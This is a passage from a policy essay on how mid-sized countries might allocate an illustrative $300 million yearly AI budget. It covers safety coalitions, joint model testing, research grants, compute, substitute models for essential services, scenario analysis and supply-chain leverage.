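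Another reply is that some people inside the American companies want outside pressure. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported on a June 2026 meeting in Ottawa, where an AI policy advocate who had recently visited California said that many people working on frontier models were "very concerned" about the pace of development and wanted middle powers "to step up to the plate". This is weak evidence of influence, because these employees do not necessarily decide what their companies do.

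### A coalition on safeguards

Speakers at the Ottawa meeting proposed that middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, form a new body, independent of the United States and China, with authority over AI companies. One policy adviser doubted that they were strong enough. If Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, the adviser said, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacks the right chips. The adviser wanted a coalition that could acquire them, but it would face the same costs and risk of defection as a joint frontier project.

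At the G7 summit that same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. Such a coalition would include the government with the most power over the developers, but it would give middle powers less independence. Britain has tried to avoid choosing between the United States and other middle powers. In April 2026, Kendall promised to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, and said this would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. By October, according to Butcher, the British government was also preparing to call for international regulation.

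Joint testing needs much less bargaining power than a pause or a treaty, and it suffers less from countries that wait for others to pay. Anyone can use a published theorem, but countries that test jointly can keep their results on an unreleased model to themselves for a few weeks. If a test shows that the model can break into the software that controls power grids, electricity companies in member countries can start repairs before the model is released, while a country that stayed out would get the warning later.

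Developers and the US government must still agree to such an arrangement, and they may trust one foreign institute with an unreleased model but not ten. Members might have to let one or two institutes do the testing, share the cost, and accept warnings without seeing all the evidence behind them.

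## What a strategy for a mid-sized country could contain

Suppose a country has $300 million a year of public money to spend on AI. This is a realistic sum, since India's national mission averages about $250 million a year. The budget that follows is only an illustration, and it assumes that a researcher or engineer costs $220,000 a year and that a pound is worth $1.33.

### Chips or grants

Leicht's estimate for a joint frontier project implies a price of roughly $100,000 per chip, including its share of the data centre. At that price, one year's budget would buy 3,000 chips, a thousandth of what the frontier project needs. The price includes a premium because the builders would be inexperienced. Britain spent about the equivalent of that annual budget on Isambard-AI and got 5,448 chips, though of an older generation.

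Three thousand chips could train a model like Switzerland's Apertus in about 12 weeks, but they would not bring the country near the frontier. According to Leicht, Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent one computing cluster. The country's yearly AI budget would cover about a week of that rent.

The same $300 million would fund 500 research projects at the Alignment Project's average of about £450,000, or $600,000. One project therefore costs as much as six chips. If the country buys *c* chips and funds *g* projects, its choices in millions of dollars are

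0.1*c* + 0.6*g* = 300.

For example, 1,200 chips would leave enough money for 300 projects.

A country that spent its whole AI budget on either computing power or research would waste money. Reviewers for the Alignment Project shortlisted only 101 proposals from a worldwide call, so a country that funded 500 a year would have to accept many weak ones. Chips lose value if they sit unused until research groups or public services are ready for them. Many projects also need both chips and research funding. A group that studies the largest open-weight models needs about 16 chips, which cost nearly three times as much as its grant.

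### A mixed portfolio

The portfolio below has six parts. The country pays for its chips in four yearly instalments.

| Part | $ million a year | What the money buys | Sign of failure within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants and posts | 75 | 50 new grants a year, 135 long-term posts, 300 doctoral students | Posts stay empty, or most graduates move abroad |
| Research compute | 30 | 800 chips, with power, storage and support staff | Many chips stand idle, or groups still rent most of their computing |
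| Testing body | 50 | 150 staff and the cost of running models | No developer gives it early access, and no ministry changes a purchase because of its results |
| Assurance for public buyers | 35 | Common tests, 80 inspectors and trials | Hospitals with test reports choose and use AI no better than hospitals without them |
| Tested substitutes | 90 | 2,600 chips, 50 engineers and a cash reserve | Essential services fail a practice cut-off |
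| Facilities shared with allies | 20 | A fifth of a $100 million joint programme | Partners still disagree about who may use what |

#### Research and its computers

The government should announce yearly grant rounds well in advance, because universities hesitate to create long-term posts when funding is irregular. It should favour local tests and independent checks, which American laboratories are unlikely to provide. This part of the strategy depends on finding enough good applicants, so if a round attracts only 30 strong proposals, the government should fund those 30 and carry the rest of the money forward.

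The 800 chips are enough for 50 groups that study large open-weight models. A larger machine would make sense only if these groups kept it in use. Some groups will need no chips of their own, so the government should allocate computing time by project instead of giving every university an equal share.

#### Testers and public buyers

Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, so a body of 150 people could do serious work. It could test any model on the market without permission, but it would need agreements with developers to test models before release. Chatham House recommends that access agreements state what each side owes the other, where data may go and when either side may suspend the arrangement. Such an agreement could not override an American export order, but it could oblige a developer to give notice when the law allows.

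A mid-sized country has some reason to negotiate with the United States soon, because it can ask for better terms while the United States still wants its business. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on research with the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the United States has a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads abroad.

The assurance money would pay for testing AI systems on the records and equipment of the hospitals and offices that buy them. The tests will achieve little unless procurement officers must look at the results. The government should also write contracts that let a ministry change suppliers. Chatham House warns that a buyer can become locked in gradually, as its data formats, software connections and staff training come to fit one company's product. Preventing this costs much less at the start than after five years.

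#### Substitutes for essential services

The largest part of the budget is insurance against losing access to foreign models. A model the size of Kimi K2.5 needs about eight chips per copy if engineers round its parameters to 8 bits, so the 2,600 chips could run about 325 copies. If each copy handled 50 requests at once, about 16,000 people could use the system simultaneously. That might be enough for hospitals and benefit payments, but not for the whole economy. In an emergency, the government could also borrow the 800 research chips.

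This insurance is worth $90 million a year only if the risk is high enough. If a long cut-off would cost the country $1 billion and the substitutes prevented all of that loss, the yearly chance of a cut-off would have to be above 9% for them to save more than they cost. If they prevented half of it, the chance would have to be above 18%. A country whose hospitals barely use AI should spend much less and increase the budget as the hospitals come to depend on it.

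The substitutes would also leave the country dependent on American hardware. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington security think tank CNAS, argues that national data centres only move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. This is a good reason to keep the cash reserve, which Chatham House recommends alongside backup agreements negotiated in advance. If chips arrived late or broke down, the country could immediately rent machines from an ally.

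A yearly drill would show whether the arrangement works. For one day, each essential service would switch off its American model and use the substitute, while testers counted errors and delays. A ministry with only a written plan may not discover problems, such as a missing password for the backup, until a real cut-off.

#### Allies

The shared programme could pay for a computer too large for any one member to use fully, or for joint tests of one new model. Chatham House thinks small groups may coordinate more easily than large blocs, and suggests that Nordic countries could use their cool climates for green data centres.

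The Alignment Project is a useful model for joint grants because researchers apply once to a fund with many backers. It also offers mentoring from the British institute's scientists, according to the UK government.

Sharing also carries the risk that a partner will withdraw. But if one of five equal contributors left a $100 million programme, the others would each have to pay only $5 million more, which would be unwelcome but affordable.

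#### What to do first

The World Economic Forum argues that getting the order and balance of an AI strategy right is harder than any single part of it. The government should start with the testers and the contract terms, because it needs to know which models work before it decides what machines to buy. It could fund the first grants at the same time, since new researchers take years to train. It can delay the largest chip orders until it has learned from the drill how much capacity the services need.

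### Carnegie's four scenarios

A budget that works today may fail if AI develops differently. Winter-Levy and colleagues, at the Carnegie Endowment, describe four scenarios that differ in the speed of frontier progress and the size of the frontier premium. In one, Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. American chip controls hold back Chinese competitors, and the US government limits who can use the best systems.

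Judging by their names, the other scenarios seem to describe fast progress with a small premium (Transform or Die), slow progress with a large premium (Tiered Access), and slow progress with a small premium (Adopt for Advantage). Winter-Levy and colleagues warn that speed and premium are linked, since large amounts of compute can produce both rapid progress and a lead for one country. The world may also move from one scenario to another.

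The table applies these scenarios to three budgets of $300 million a year. The first puts $240 million into chips, enough to buy 9,600 over four years, nearly as many as Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has. The second puts $240 million into grants, posts and testers. The third is the mixed portfolio. The results, which do not come from Carnegie, are judgements about what such budgets could do.

| Scenario | Mostly compute | Mostly research | Mixed |
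|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World (fast, large premium) | Plenty of chips, but only weak models to run | Skilled people who cannot study the best models | Basic services continue on weak models |
| Transform or Die (fast, small premium) | Strong free models and room to run them | Many results arrive too late | Services adapt, but capacity runs short |
| Tiered Access (slow, large premium) | Chips alone may not earn better access | Respected testers may help the country qualify | Some help from a smaller group of testers |
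| Adopt for Advantage (slow, small premium) | Capacity the country could have rented | Time for research to mature, but little help with using it | Tests and trials help public bodies adopt AI |

All three budgets do badly in Chokepoint World, because none of them can buy a frontier model. The compute budget would at least keep many routine services running. The research budget would do worst, because it provides few machines to fall back on and American companies would have strong reasons to hire the best researchers it funds.

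The research budget also does worse than the others in Transform or Die. Strong models would be available to everyone, including criminals and foreign competitors, and companies would have to reorganise within months. A five-year study of how to check a model's answers might produce a useful method, but the country would need to run today's models on a large scale long before the study ended. The mixed portfolio would also do poorly, because it would buy only about a third as many chips as the compute budget.

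If AI progresses slowly, the order is reversed. In Adopt for Advantage, good models are cheap, several suppliers compete, and the difference between countries comes from how well they use AI. Leicht and Ball argue that adapting AI to government and the economy is a race in which middle powers can even lead. A country that had spent most of its money on chips would own something it could easily rent, and would lack the testers and inspectors who could help a cautious hospital choose an AI system. The chips would be more useful in Tiered Access if the US government required secure domestic data centres as a condition for sharing its best models.

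The mixed portfolio never comes last in these comparisons, partly because it contains some of everything. A government confident about the future could do better with a more concentrated budget, but such confidence is hard to justify. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that both the United States and China are divided internally over whether the race will end in military competition, which would affect how closely they guard their models.

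#### Supply-chain leverage

Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that controlling a supply-chain bottleneck is valuable in "almost every technological future", and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers the most. None of the three budgets includes money for this. A country would have to take money from another part of its budget or use measures that cost little.

Chatham House suggests first auditing the country's suppliers, then concentrating investment on one or two areas. The audit might show, for example, that a small domestic company makes a part that every large data centre needs. The government could then screen foreign bids for the company and fund training for its engineers. Spending a few million dollars this way could improve the country's access to AI more than spending the same amount on chips.

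Leverage can also turn into dependence. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) calls Leicht's proposal to combine Europe's industrial strengths with American frontier models "a recipe for further capture". The criticism is strongest when a manufacturer sends its production data to an American laboratory, because the laboratory may learn enough to help the manufacturer's competitors. It applies much less to a company that sells a machine or material and keeps the knowledge of how to make it. Before signing a partnership, a government should therefore ask what the American company will still need from the country in five years.

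### How a country's assets change the budget

The table adapts the portfolio to four kinds of country. All figures are illustrative and in millions of dollars a year.

| Part | Cheap power | Strong universities | Supply bottleneck | Few of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants and posts | 35 | 110 | 40 | 15 |
| Research compute | 20 | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Testing body | 40 | 45 | 40 | 20 |
| Assurance for public buyers | 35 | 35 | 30 | 70 |
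| Tested substitutes | 75 | 50 | 55 | 120 |
| Shared facilities | 15 | 20 | 15 | 70 |
| Grid connections and sites | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protecting the bottleneck | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

#### Cheap power

Cheap electricity would save little money on a small national computer. By Leicht's figures, each installed chip draws about 1.8 kilowatts, so the mixed portfolio's 3,400 chips need about 6 megawatts. Running them all year would cost $5.4 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and $2.2 million at 4 cents, a saving of about 1% of the country's AI budget.

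The same price difference is worth more than $500 million a year to a foreign developer with a one-gigawatt data centre. The country should therefore use its electricity mainly to bargain for access, and spend $80 million a year on grid connections and site preparation. Forethought adds that foreign data centres would strengthen AI companies in disputes with their own government, which gives the companies another reason to agree.

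Low prices are not enough if construction takes too long. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, and its projects are also faster, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Other countries can build quickly when they have to. Leicht cites Germany, which is known for slow infrastructure projects but built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis.

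An energy exporter with a large investment fund could also buy shares in AI companies, as Forethought suggests. The shares would return some of the profits that flow abroad but bring little influence. At a valuation of $900 billion, $300 million would buy about 0.03% of Anthropic.

#### Strong universities

A country with strong universities can spend more on grants before it runs out of good proposals, and it needs more compute to support the research. It could also lead a joint fund, as Britain does, to attract foreign money to subjects it cares about. But it should not pay for this by cutting help for public buyers, because Canada's experience suggests that better research may not reach hospitals unless somebody helps them test and buy the results.

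This country takes a larger risk by spending $50 million on substitutes instead of $90 million. It could reduce that risk by requiring groups that use the public machine to give it up during a cut-off.

#### A supply-chain bottleneck

Carnegie's conclusion applies most directly to a country that already makes something the AI industry cannot easily replace. Such a country should first keep its lead, since customers will look for another supplier if it threatens them or falls behind. The $100 million could pay for specialist training and for research with the company that makes the product. In return, the government should get a say in any sale of the company and ask the company's largest American customers to support guaranteed access to frontier models.

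Creating a new bottleneck is a much longer-term bet. Winter-Levy and colleagues note that Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. Few finance ministers can wait that long, and many similar bets fail with little notice. Countries also tend to overestimate their positions. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which compares strengths at each layer of AI supply, finds areas where middle powers will struggle to make credible plans for technological sovereignty.

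#### Few of these assets

A country with expensive power, ordinary universities and no bottleneck should spend most of its money on using AI well. It can rely on allies' tests for general questions about a model and keep a small team to check how the model works with local languages, forms and equipment. It does not need to train a model from scratch. CNAS reports that most countries with model projects instead adapt open-weight models to local languages and data, at a fraction of the cost.

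Such a country has little to offer when it negotiates alone, so $70 million of its budget goes to shared facilities. Rhodium Group suggests that the combined size of several markets may sometimes matter more than national self-sufficiency. If six countries bought AI together under one contract, a supplier that refused to keep an older model available would lose six customers.

The choice of suppliers is also growing. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) describes how China, India and the Gulf states are expanding the AI technology they offer to countries in the Global South. A mid-sized country with few assets could invite the same suppliers to bid. Some will resell American models or use American chips, so the country's testers should check which models and chips each product uses before counting it as an alternative.
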